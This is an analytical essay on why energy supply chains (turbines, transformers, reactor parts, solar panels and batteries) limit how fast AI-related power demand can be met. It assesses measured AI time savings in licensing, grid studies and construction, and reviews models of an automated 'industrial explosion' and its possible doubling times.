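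Some buyers are settling for smaller turbines. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, counts 846 turbines ordered worldwide in 2025, totaling 100 GW, up from 399 turbines and 58 GW in 2024. The average size ordered therefore fell from about 146 MW to 119 MW. Noble puts the wait at 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines and more than five years for large ones, The Vanguard USA reports.

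Prices have risen as the queue has grown. In Utility Dive, Noble put the average at $3,000 per kilowatt in March 2026, up from $2,000 six months earlier. Noble's figure probably covers the whole plant, because it is five times the $600 per kilowatt that IWR Online expects turbine equipment to cost. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews.

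### How much of the slow growth is a choice?

GE Vernova aims to produce 20 GW of turbines a year by late 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Going from 20 to 30 GW in four years means continuous growth of about 10% a year, which would double output in nearly seven years. Growth may be faster in the run-up to the late 2026 target, since the company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year, although shipments vary a lot between quarters.

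Turbine makers have good reason to be careful about adding capacity. American developers completed about 10 GW of gas plants in 1999 and more than 50 GW in 2002. Orders then collapsed, leaving the industry with far too much capacity. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, while customers wanted about 110. GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business that year. GE's purchase of the French company Alstom's energy business led to a $23 billion write-down, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*.

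Executives still talk as if they remember this. Christian Bruch, who runs Siemens Energy, wants to use the current steady growth to avoid restructuring later, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026). GE Vernova's finance chief credits its better margins partly to discipline in accepting orders. Neither company is short of money, since GE Vernova has doubled its planned share buybacks to $20 billion and Siemens Energy plans another €9 billion by 2030. They could spend some of that on furnaces if they expected the demand to last.

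Turbine production also faces physical limits. Some manufacturers have shipped turbines without blades, which they would not do if they were holding back output only to protect prices. Machine tools are the easier part of an expansion. GE Vernova has found room for about 325 new ones in its existing turbine plants and expects to have installed 400 by the end of 2026. Blade casting is harder to expand because a new foundry has to order furnaces, train workers, cast trial blades and prove to the turbine maker that they will last. This probably takes two to four years, so even unlimited money would add little output before 2029.

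Guaranteed demand would mostly matter after manufacturers have filled their current orders. A factory making 40 GW a year would get through GE Vernova's 116 GW order book in less than three years, long before the factory's new equipment had paid for itself. A customer that promised to buy 40 GW a year for fifteen years, whether or not it still needed the turbines, would take on the risk of demand falling before then. At $600 per kilowatt, the turbines would cost $24 billion a year, not much more than the chips in a single 1 GW data centre. The guarantee would also have to cover the foundries and forges that supply the turbine maker, because they can go bankrupt in a slump even if the turbine maker doesn't.

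The US government did something similar in the Second World War, when it paid for aircraft factories and leased them to manufacturers. Output rose from about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 to nearly 86,000 in 1943, doubling roughly every nine months. The aircraft industry could draw on car factories and unemployed workers, but turbine makers have no comparable reserve of foundries that can cast blades. The turbine boom that ended in 2002 is a closer guide. American completions grew fivefold in three years, although some of those turbines would otherwise have gone to other countries.

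On this evidence, manufacturers have chosen to double production every seven years, though doubling every three or four years looks physically possible with guaranteed demand. Even the faster rate is far slower than the seven-month doubling at the largest AI sites.

### Transformers and switchgear

Almost every large power plant needs a transformer to raise its voltage for the grid, and a data centre needs others to lower it again. The average wait for a transformer rose from 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, and the largest took 80 to 210 weeks, according to EPRI Journal's *Tackling Supply Chain Challenges with Advanced Manufacturing* (2025).

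A large transformer is slow to build, even though it has no fast-moving parts or exotic alloys. Its core is a stack of thin sheets of a special magnetic steel that only one American company makes. Workers wind copper around large cylinders and insulate it with paper, and a big winding can take weeks. The assembled core and windings then spend days in a vacuum oven, because moisture left in the paper would shorten the transformer's life. The factory puts them in a tank, fills it with oil, and tests the transformer with voltage surges that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers may have to take the whole unit apart.

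Utilities often specify their own voltages, dimensions and fittings, so many large transformers are close to one-off designs. Each one also needs bushings, the insulated fittings that carry high-voltage current through the wall of the tank. Trench Group, which specializes in bushings, has yearly revenue of $1.4 billion and a backlog of nearly $5 billion, with some work already booked for the 2030s. GE Vernova agreed in October to buy it for $9 billion. The purchase mainly changes who owns the existing factories, but a Trench plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, will add capacity and should start making equipment for 765-kilovolt lines in late 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B* (2026).

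Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, Penrod reports. That is the same growth rate as GE Vernova's turbine plan, a doubling time of about seven years. The company expects its revenue to grow faster, by 14% to 16% in the year to September 2027, led by gas and grid equipment, according to cash.ch's *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* (2026). Revenue also rises with prices, so it overstates how quickly the factories are growing.

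Switchgear disconnects a circuit when something goes wrong. Medium-voltage switchgear comes in cabinets that a factory can assemble in volume, and a manufacturer can add an assembly line much faster than a forge can add a giant press. High-voltage breakers are harder to make because they must interrupt very large currents within a few hundredths of a second, and every new design has to pass tests in one of the world's few specialised laboratories.

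Solid-state transformers could eventually relieve part of the shortage. They use power electronics to convert electricity at high frequency, which allows a much smaller core. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova has an order for a 6 MW outdoor unit from a large data-centre operator. A 1 GW site would need well over a hundred such units, and their manufacturers would compete for power semiconductors instead of magnetic steel.

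### Reactor parts and fuel

A large reactor's pressure vessel is a steel cylinder with walls about 20 cm thick that has to hold hot, pressurised water for sixty years or more. Forges make its rings from ingots that can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Welders join the rings, furnaces relieve the stress in the welds, and inspectors check the steel for hidden cracks with ultrasound. This usually takes around three years. Only a few companies can forge the biggest pieces, most of them in Japan, China, South Korea, Russia and France.

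The world connected about 7 GW of new reactors to its grids in 2024, compared with around 30 GW a year in the mid-1980s. Suppliers outside Asia and Russia shrank when orders stopped. China has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022. Small reactors don't need the largest forgings, but a company would need many orders before it built a factory to make the reactors.

New reactors also need fuel, and the first load contains about three years' worth, so building many reactors at once raises demand for enriched uranium well before it raises electricity output. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States has banned imports of Russian uranium, with waivers that expire at the end of 2027. Western companies are adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Some newer reactor designs need more highly enriched fuel, which American suppliers make only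 in small amounts.

### Solar panels and batteries

Factories that make solar panels and batteries have far more room to increase their output.

| Product | Yearly factory capacity | Yearly orders or installations | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 60 to 70 GW | 100 GW ordered in 2025 | None |
| Large transformers | No reliable world total | Waits of 80 to 210 weeks in 2024 | None |
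| Reactor components | At least 10 GW, mostly in China | 7 GW connected in 2024 | Little outside Asia and Russia |
| Solar panels | More than 1,100 GW at the end of 2024 | About 600 GW installed in 2024 | About 500 GW |
| Battery cells | About 3,000 GWh in 2024 | About 1,000 GWh in 2024 | Up to 2,000 GWh |

The world's capacity to make solar panels was about 460 GW a year at the end of 2021 and doubled in less than two and a half years, partly because a panel production line is easier to copy than a turbine foundry. Furnaces melt purified silicon and slowly pull it into crystals. Saws slice the crystals into wafers, and other machines treat and print the wafers to make cells, then seal the cells behind glass. Chinese equipment makers sell complete lines for these steps, and a new factory can start production within a year or two.

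The other reason is that investors and local governments in China accepted the risk of overbuilding, which turbine makers refuse to take. Dozens of solar companies expanded together, prices fell below cost, and the largest manufacturers lost billions of dollars and dismissed about a third of their workers. The resulting spare capacity would help a buyer who suddenly wanted a lot of electricity.

Panels from the idle factories could supply much more electricity than AI now uses. Manufacturers rate panels by their output in ideal sunlight, and a reasonable guess is that panels at a sunny site average 20% of that. An extra 500 GW of panels would then produce 100 GW on average, nearly twice what all the world's data centres drew in 2025. To supply data centres around the clock, the panels would need about 16 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt of average output, or 1,600 GWh in total, which is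 most of the spare battery factory capacity in the table. That spare capacity has probably shrunk since, because orders for grid batteries grew very quickly in 2025, and many of the idle lines make cells for cars. Batteries would therefore run short before panels did.

China has more than 80% of the world's capacity at each main stage of solar manufacturing, and about the same share for battery cells. A Chinese AI company could draw on this capacity directly, while an American one faces tariffs on panels from China and Southeast Asia, an import ban on goods linked to forced labour, and tax rules that penalise Chinese components. American factories can assemble about as many panels as the country installs, but they import most of the cells. Building cell and wafer factories in the United States would take a few years and cost more. The US government could get panels sooner by lifting the tariffs,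 but the country would then depend more on a rival.

Gas turbine makers also depend on China, which produces most of the world's yttrium, a metal used in the ceramic coating on turbine blades. Chinese exporters have needed government licences to sell yttrium abroad since April 2025, so a late licence could delay a manufacturer's turbine deliveries even if it had enough foundries.

### Which manufacturing steps could AI shorten?

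AI that can plan but not handle materials would help most with steps where engineers, buyers and inspectors spend time on decisions. The table separates these from steps that depend on machines, heat or testing.

| Product | Better planning could shorten | Needs machines, furnace time or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Scheduling of foundries; finding why castings fail; approving substitute parts | Growing crystals; heat-treating discs; coating; proving a new foundry's blades |
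| Transformers | Custom design; quotes; ordering bushings early | Winding; drying in an oven; high-voltage tests |
| Switchgear | Wiring drawings; matching cabinets to each site | Making breakers; laboratory tests of new designs |
| Reactor parts and fuel | Quality records; order of inspections | Forging; welding; enrichment; radiation tests of new fuel |
| Solar panels and batteries | Factory layout; finding faults on the line | Pulling silicon crystals; test-charging and ageing battery cells |

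The largest gain for turbines may come from scrapping fewer blades. Edgar Lara-Curzio, who chaired the Oak Ridge workshop, called for technologies that improve yields, meaning the share of parts that pass inspection, until the United States has more factories. Suppose a foundry scraps 30 of every 100 blades, and AI that studies its furnace records finds enough of the causes to halve the scrap. The foundry would ship 85 good blades instead of 70, an increase of 21% with no new furnace, which equals almost two years of growth at the rate GE Vernova plans. Further gains of this kind would be limited, because eliminating the remaining scrap would add only 15 more blades.

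Standard designs would save more time in the transformer industry. Larson, executive editor of the trade magazine POWER, says companies that cope well with late deliveries have standardised parts and clear rules for substituting one for another. An AI system could write such rules and check whether one utility's spare transformer would suit another. The utilities would still have to agree on common voltages and sizes, and each has reasons to prefer its own.

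Robots would help more on the factory floor, where they could wind copper, load furnaces and inspect blades all night, increasing output from the same building. But they would not make crystals grow faster or paper insulation dry sooner. Once a factory has automated the work around its ovens and furnaces, it needs more of them to keep growing, and those have to be manufactured too.

New production methods could remove some of the slow steps. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, working with Siemens, have 3D-printed large rotating blades for steam turbines from melted metal wire. They turned to printing because American suppliers no longer make small batches of castings and forgings above 100 or 200 pounds. Steam turbine blades run far cooler than the first rows of blades in a gas turbine, where printed blades would have to perform as well as single-crystal ones. AI could suggest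 better alloys and printing settings for those rows, but the manufacturer would still have to run the blades hot for thousands of hours to see whether they last.

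## What have AI and robots sped up so far?

Most of the measured time savings from AI in energy construction are in paperwork and data preparation, which happen before building starts. Robots have begun working on solar farms, but the best-known figures for them come from the companies that own or sell them. Some of the time savings for documents are also less certain than they appear, because experts estimated them after reading an AI draft, and nobody timed the same job with and without AI.

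### Reactor licence documents

A reactor developer has to write a document that describes the plant and analyses what could go wrong, in the form the regulator expects. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of such a document at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal centre for reactor research. The tool searched the laboratory's engineering files for relevant passages, and several AI agents (programs that carry out a task in steps on their own) shared the research, writing and reviewing. The chapter was a general description of a test facility and a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside it.

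The laboratory's nuclear safety analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the usual writing time, though they had no earlier chapter in the same format for comparison. The paper later calls this saving "demonstrated", which is too strong for an estimate. The analysts also found that the draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which this reactor did not have, and gave a thermal output of 600 MW for a facility that can host at most 20 MW. Scraps of conversation between the agents were left in the text. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, because the government's secure cloud did not yet offer anything newer. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

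In a second test, a company called Everstar used its AI tool to convert an existing safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into the format of an NRC licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day. The Department of Energy (2026), which was a partner in the project along with Microsoft, says a team would typically need four to six weeks. One expert checked the result and, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that others will correct. The team used open-source documents, and a pilot with real, approved safety analyses is still to come.

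Companies and laboratories are using these tools on a small scale. In slides on the NRC's website, Microsoft lists pilots including one for a microreactor from the start-up Radiant and one for the licence renewal of Idaho State University's teaching reactor, which produces only a few watts.

Writing the application can delay a reactor, because the NRC can't start its review without one. But much of the writing has to wait for the engineering, and six weeks is less than 1% of the 15 years that Vogtle 3 took from application to operation. AI could save more time during the review, when NRC staff send questions and the developer redoes calculations. Everstar's tool also flagged information that an NRC application would need but the source document lacked. If a developer filled such gaps before applying, the NRC might ask fewer rounds of questions, each of which can take months. The department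 cites a study by Idaho's reactor innovation centre on the potential to cut review cycles by up to half, but the two tests above measured only the drafting.

### Environmental reviews

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI, tested AI agents on writing sections of the environmental studies that the National Environmental Policy Act requires. Nineteen experts wrote instructions and marking criteria for each of 102 sections taken from published environmental impact statements. The agents received the source documents and took between 8 and 14 minutes on average to write a section.

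A panel of AI judges gave the best agent, Claude Code, an average of 3.75 out of 5, and 3.47 for accuracy, which was a weak point of every system. The human experts who wrote the tasks gave it 4.1 on a sample of 25. That score is inflated because they marked only the best of its five drafts for each task, as picked by the AI judges. A second set of experts gave broadly similar marks, so the task writers do not seem to have been lenient. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

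The estimate of time saved comes from OpenAI (2026), which had a product in the test. The 19 experts judged that agents could potentially save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. This is far less than a ten-minute draft suggests, presumably because someone still has to check every fact. The Department of Energy has since repeated the figure in its slides. OpenAI also expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks", but the benchmark didn't test this.

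Suppose a full environmental study takes two years and staff spend six months of that drafting. Cutting drafting time by 15% would shorten the study by less than a month. The agency would still have to survey wildlife in the right season and wait for public comments. The shorter study would speed up only the few long transmission lines and pipelines that are waiting on nothing else.

### Interconnection studies

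Grid operators have used automation on real projects for longer, and on far more of them. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, adopted SUGAR, a program from the company Pearl Street that is closer to conventional engineering software than to a chatbot. It solves the equations for power flow across a network and looks for upgrades that would fix any overloads.

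In 2024 Pearl Street said that SUGAR would complete first-stage studies in a day, according to pv magazine's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024). MISO found that 99.2% of SUGAR's results matched its earlier analysis, according to webinar answers from ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers. It concluded that SUGAR was effective and faster than its old process. Even with the faster software, the groups of projects that had applied in 2022 and 2023 were behind schedule again by January 2026, and MISO was still working to produce results through the new automated process, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*.

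The Southwest Power Pool has done better. Jennifer Swierczek, in slides for the grid operator, describes automation as "key in clearing" its backlog. The operator used software from Pearl Street, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and GridUnity, and had signed agreements for 30 GW by September 2025. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, by the outside consultancy Grid Strategies, finds that the operator studied 340 GW in two years and credits both a more efficient process and automation. Nobody has separated the two effects, and stricter rules that drive out speculative projects also make the remaining ones easier to study. Still, this is the strongest evidence that AI or related software has saved months on real power projects.

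PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's electricity grid project, Tapestry, to read applications, check the proof that a developer controls its site and point staff to possible problems. In April, PJM (2026) said it expected the tool to shorten studies. By August, it had accepted 715 projects totalling 201.5 GW into the first group to go through its reformed process, and it planned to evaluate HyperQ as the group advanced (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026). Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the tool frees staff for other work, but does not say how much time it saves. Tapestry told Utility Dive in 2025 that it had helped Chile's grid operator cut some planning tasks from several days to a few hours, but this is a vendor's account of a different grid.

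AWS, another vendor, says its agents cut data preparation at the utility Duke Energy from about two weeks to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. The agents prepare the files and run the utility's usual simulation software, and engineers make the decisions. Two weeks is under 1% of a five-year wait, but the saving would matter more if engineers had to repeat the preparation each time a developer withdrew.

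In *How AI can accelerate energy grid expansion and reduce your bill*, Xie and Zhang (2025) think that AI agents running simulations in parallel could shorten the study of a large new electricity user from months to weeks, but they offer no measurement. Xie is a Harvard engineering professor who also sits on the board of PJM, the biggest US power grid. In November, PJM proposed a rule change that would save more time. It would combine the separate studies of power plants, transmission lines and large users, cutting the process from two years to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. An association of data-centre companies fears that combining the studies could cause longer delays.

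PJM has also signed agreements for 51 GW of generation that is not yet running. Faster studies would not help many of these projects, which PJM says have been abandoned or are waiting for state permits and equipment.

### Robots on building sites

Solar farms are a good place to start using construction robots because the work is repetitive. The American power company AES has built a robot called Maximo that lifts panels onto their frames and uses cameras to position them. AES says the robot halves the time and cost of this step. The company aimed to install 100 MW of panels with Maximo by 2025, about 0.2% of the roughly 50 GW that American developers installed in 2024.

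Another American company, Built Robotics, sells a self-driving machine that hammers in the steel posts. It claims that a crew of two can install up to 300 posts a day. If a 100 MW farm needs 15,000 posts, one machine would take 50 working days at that rate and three would take 17. But a developer could also add conventional machines and crews, so the robots mainly help where workers are scarce or expensive.

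Suppose crews spend four months of a 14-month solar project mounting panels. Halving that time would save at most two months, and less if other crews are still laying cable. In much of the United States, the finished farm would then have to wait for its grid connection. But a farm that supplies a data centre directly, without a grid connection, would start delivering power sooner.

Driverless earthmoving has a longer record in mining. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless haul trucks in Australia worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver. This is the company's own estimate, but it is based on a large fleet and years of experience. Mine trucks repeat the same routes on a closed site, while the ground and traffic on a power plant construction site change every week. Earthworks also take up only the first few months of building a gas plant or reactor.

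### Turbines, solar materials and fusion

Engineers can train a neural network on thousands of past simulations of air flowing through a turbine. The network then predicts the flow around a new blade shape in seconds, where a full simulation can take hours or days, so the engineers can try many more shapes. Companies' published savings from such work are hard to interpret. For example, Sinha Roy and colleagues cite $1.6 billion that the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova reported saving through digital engineering, but that figure covers more than AI and measures money rather than time. Faster design would not shorten the current wait for turbines, because the shortage is of blades for existing models.

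A German-led team reported in 2024 that it had used an AI model to search a million possible molecules for perovskite cells, a newer type of solar cell that factories could make with less material and heat than silicon. The team made about 150 of the molecules, and the best gave a cell that turned about 26% of sunlight into electricity. AI saved a great many experiments, but it is harder to say how many years it saved, because nobody ran the search without it and perovskites have not yet been shown to last for decades outdoors. Silicon panels are already plentiful, so a better cell would not by itself get a solar farm finished sooner, though it could later reduce the land, steel and labour needed for each gigawatt.

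Fusion researchers reported in 2024 that an AI controller at the DIII-D machine in San Diego, which holds hot plasma in place with magnets, could predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Avoiding the instability keeps some experiments from ending early. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid, so there is no construction schedule to measure the benefit against.

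### The government's targets

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a federal programme to apply AI to science and energy. Its goals are much larger than any gains its laboratories have measured. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* aims for "at least 2x schedule acceleration" in nuclear design, licensing, manufacturing and construction, and for operating costs to fall by more than half. In a separate announcement, the department says AI could help grid planners and operators make decisions 20 to 100 times faster. It sets no numerical target for fusion.

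Doubling the pace at Vogtle 3 would have saved more than seven years. That target is out of reach without much faster construction, because eliminating licensing would have saved less than four years. The grid target is easier to meet but may matter less. For example, if simulations take one month of a five-year wait, running them 100 times faster saves about a month.

The US Department of Energy has offered $293 million for work on the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges, or about $11 million each if it divides the money evenly. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a review by the think tank Institute for Progress, the challenges come largely from research the national laboratories were already doing. Some of the progress would therefore have come without the programme.

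### Which savings would reach first power?

| Step | Reported saving | Source of the figure | Does the step set the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reactor safety chapter | About half the writing time | Laboratory's own reviewers (estimate) | Sometimes, before the NRC review |
| Converting a reactor document for the NRC | 4 to 6 weeks cut to 1 day | Department of Energy, a project partner | Sometimes, before the NRC review |
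| Drafting an environmental study | Up to 15% of drafting time | Experts' estimate, published by OpenAI | For some power lines and pipelines |
| Preparing data for a grid study | 2 weeks cut to hours | AWS, the vendor | Only if the study is waiting for it |
| Studying a large backlog of grid requests | Not measured separately from reform | Southwest Power Pool; outside consultancy | Often, for solar farms |
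| Mounting solar panels | Half the time | AES, the owner of the robot | Rarely, while farms wait for the grid |

When AI only plans and people do the building, the measured time savings are hours, days or weeks. Savings of months are likely in the Southwest Power Pool's backlog, but they come from new rules as well as software. No measurement shows a saving of years, and none covers turbine delivery or the construction of long transmission lines, which can take longer than all the paperwork.

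It is too early to expect much better evidence. Most of these tools came into use in 2025 or 2026, and no one has yet followed a project that used one through to its first electricity. PJM expects to sign agreements with its first HyperQ group in 2028, so many of those plants won't open until the 2030s. Some researchers estimate that AI could multiply workers' output tenfold by directing them minute by minute, but the trials did not test this larger possible gain. They used AI to draft documents and prepare data, not to direct construction crews.

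## How fast could a fully automated industry double its electricity output?

The estimate that AI could raise workers' output tenfold comes from Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*. Their paper, a Forethought research note that they describe as rough, divides an industrial explosion into three stages:

- With AI-directed human labour, AI systems tell people what to do, and people still do the physical work.
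- In fully autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines replace the workers and build more robots and factories without human help.
- With nanotechnology, machines on a very small scale build almost anything that physics allows. Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

They expect all this to start after AI has automated mental work. Data on physical tasks are expensive to gather, and a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends but would need years to build millions of robots.

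### Tenfold output from AI-directed workers

Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch each task and advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate how much output could rise. More productive workers would double output, because the very best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better-run firms would triple it, because the top firms produce about three times the average. The number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs to AI and moved to sites and factories. The product is twelve, which they round down to about ten. In a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, the gain comes "within a few years".

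These inputs are generous. "Very best" means three standard deviations above the mean, or about one worker in 740, and AI would have to bring everyone close to that person's level. Top firms are ahead partly because they hire better workers, so the gains from better firms and better workers overlap. Top firms also own better equipment, which other firms can't get through advice alone. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by comparing the average firm with one only two standard deviations above it.

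American plant data suggest a much smaller gain. A factory at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50% more output than the average factory in its industry from the same total of labour, equipment and materials. Management, research, software and education explain only about a third of this gap. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by around 12%, although output per worker could rise by more. Doubling the number of workers would not double output unless they also had more machines.

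The gain for electricity would be smaller still. A turbine can't exceed its rated output however well its operators work, so AI would have to help by getting new plants built sooner. In the earlier example of a gas plant, the developer waits four years for a turbine and then builds for two and a half. Crews working ten times as fast would finish in three months, so the plant would open after 4.25 years instead of 6.5. Saving more time would require the foundries to speed up too, and their output depends on furnaces as well as people.

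### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar measure how fast an industry could grow once robots replace the crews by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. They estimate that a fully automated industry with today's machines could double its robots in about a year, though they conclude "a few years" in the appendix where they derive this figure.

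One of their methods starts from the value that factories add, meaning sales minus purchases of materials and energy. If robots did all the work, owners would pay no wages and could spend all the value added on more factories. Dividing the value of the factories by their yearly value added gives the time they would need to pay for a copy of themselves. American manufacturers own about $5 trillion of buildings, equipment and intellectual property and add about $3 trillion of value a year, so they would need about 1.7 years. New factories could also start contributing before the last one was finished. With continuous reinvestment, and 8% of the capital wearing out each year, the doubling time falls to about 1.3 years.

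This leaves out much of the supply chain. Twice as many factories need twice as much ore, freight and electricity, so mines, railways and power plants have to grow too. Power plants are the hardest of these to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the capital behind today's American electricity supply at about $7.60 for each dollar of yearly output. If 60 cents of that dollar is value added, a power company would need almost 13 years of value added to pay for a copy of itself. Electricity output can double quickly only if other industries supply most of the equipment.

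Davidson and Hadshar also have reasons to expect a faster start. Their calculation assumes that robots build factories from scratch, but real companies could convert existing factories and employ people alongside the robots. Solar panel, smartphone and electric car production have each doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

### Would the doublings get faster?

If the cost of making robots halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look at how many times an industry must double its production before its costs halve.

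| Industry | Doublings of output needed to halve the cost | Cost cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Energy technologies | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its data. For farming, chips and the whole economy, the researchers counted doublings of research spending instead of output, so those rows are only roughly comparable with the others.

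Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of robots must double one to five times before its doubling time halves. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The stock of robots would be 512 times as large after just over five years. But energy technologies may need as many as ten doublings of output, a thousandfold increase, to halve their cost. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital with a poor learning curve could slow the growth of the rest.

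They also extend the curves to a physical limit on the number of robots. If humanoid robots ran on 100 watts each, as people do, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth would power 100 trillion of them, using about 3,000 times as much electricity as the world does now. At that point the number of robots would double in days on their cautious assumption, in hours on their middle one, and in less than a second on the most aggressive. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust a learning curve extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude. Davidson and Hadshar rely more on biology, where fruit flies in good conditions can double their numbers in days.

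### How input-output tables give a maximum growth rate

Binder instead accounts for the suppliers by using input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American statisticians still compile the tables from business surveys. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

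Suppose an economy has only two industries, power plants and steel mills, and "steel" stands for every kind of metal and machinery. Robots do all the work for free, and nobody consumes anything. Each dollar of steel takes 10 cents of electricity to make. Each dollar of yearly steel output requires $1 worth of mills, and each dollar of yearly electricity output requires $8 worth of power plants. Both are made entirely of steel. Mills lose 10% of their value a year and power plants lose 3%.

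| | Steel mills | Power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a year | $100 | $10 |
| Steel in the buildings and machines | $100 | $80 |
| Steel for repairs | $10 | $2.40 |
| Steel left for expansion | $48.70 | $38.90 |

The mills make $100 of steel a year. Repairs take $12.40, which leaves $87.60 to expand a capital stock of $180, so both industries can grow at 48.7% a year. Growing continuously at that rate, they double every 1.4 years. No other division of the steel gives faster sustained growth. If the mills took more, they would soon run short of electricity, and if the power plants took more, the extra electricity would have no use.

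The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum growth rate for any number of industries. In symbols, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, A holds the inputs that each industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, B the capital that each industry needs, and g is the growth rate. The maximum is the g for which a set of positive outputs satisfies all the equations. That set of outputs also shows what the fastest-growing economy would make. In Binder's solution for the United States, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to about 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

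### About one doubling a year with today's methods

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and adds two more industries to supply robots and computing. It assumes that every industry keeps its present methods, except that machines replace the workers. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of four full-time employees, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130. The figure of 130 rests on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

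The maximum growth rate depends on how many hours the machines run. At today's hours it is 0.56 a year, which doubles output in 1.2 years. If factories are staffed around the clock but still stop for maintenance, it is 0.79 a year, which doubles output in about 11 months. These figures leave out some costs, which Binder then adds one by one.

| Assumption, with factories staffed around the clock | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
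|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction also need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment also waits 1 month and new buildings 6 months before use | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay for a general audience, writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth. A fall of more than 40% looks significant, though the economy would still double about every 18 months.

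He repeated the main calculation for 18 rich countries with less detailed tables. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where the data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He found no reliable figures for China.

### Lags, saving and fuel

A construction lag matters more in a fast-growing economy because the materials in a half-built factory could have been producing something elsewhere. If capital would grow at rate A with no delay, but each new piece takes L years to come into use, the actual rate g solves

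g = A × e^(−gL)

For A = 0.79 and a lag of six months, g is 0.59. Binder's full model gives 0.58 when buildings and equipment both have a six-month lag. The lag is about half the construction time because builders commit materials throughout construction, so a factory that takes six months to build has a lag of about three months.

Binder thinks round-the-clock robot crews could build most structures in three to six months, and cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days. American gas plants currently take two to three years to build, so their lag is 12 to 18 months. If buildings had a two-year lag and equipment had none, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

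Saving has a larger effect. Binder estimates that the automated economy would double every 20 months if people consumed half of what it made. He expects owners to reinvest more than that because they would otherwise fall behind rivals. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the output of the second after two years.

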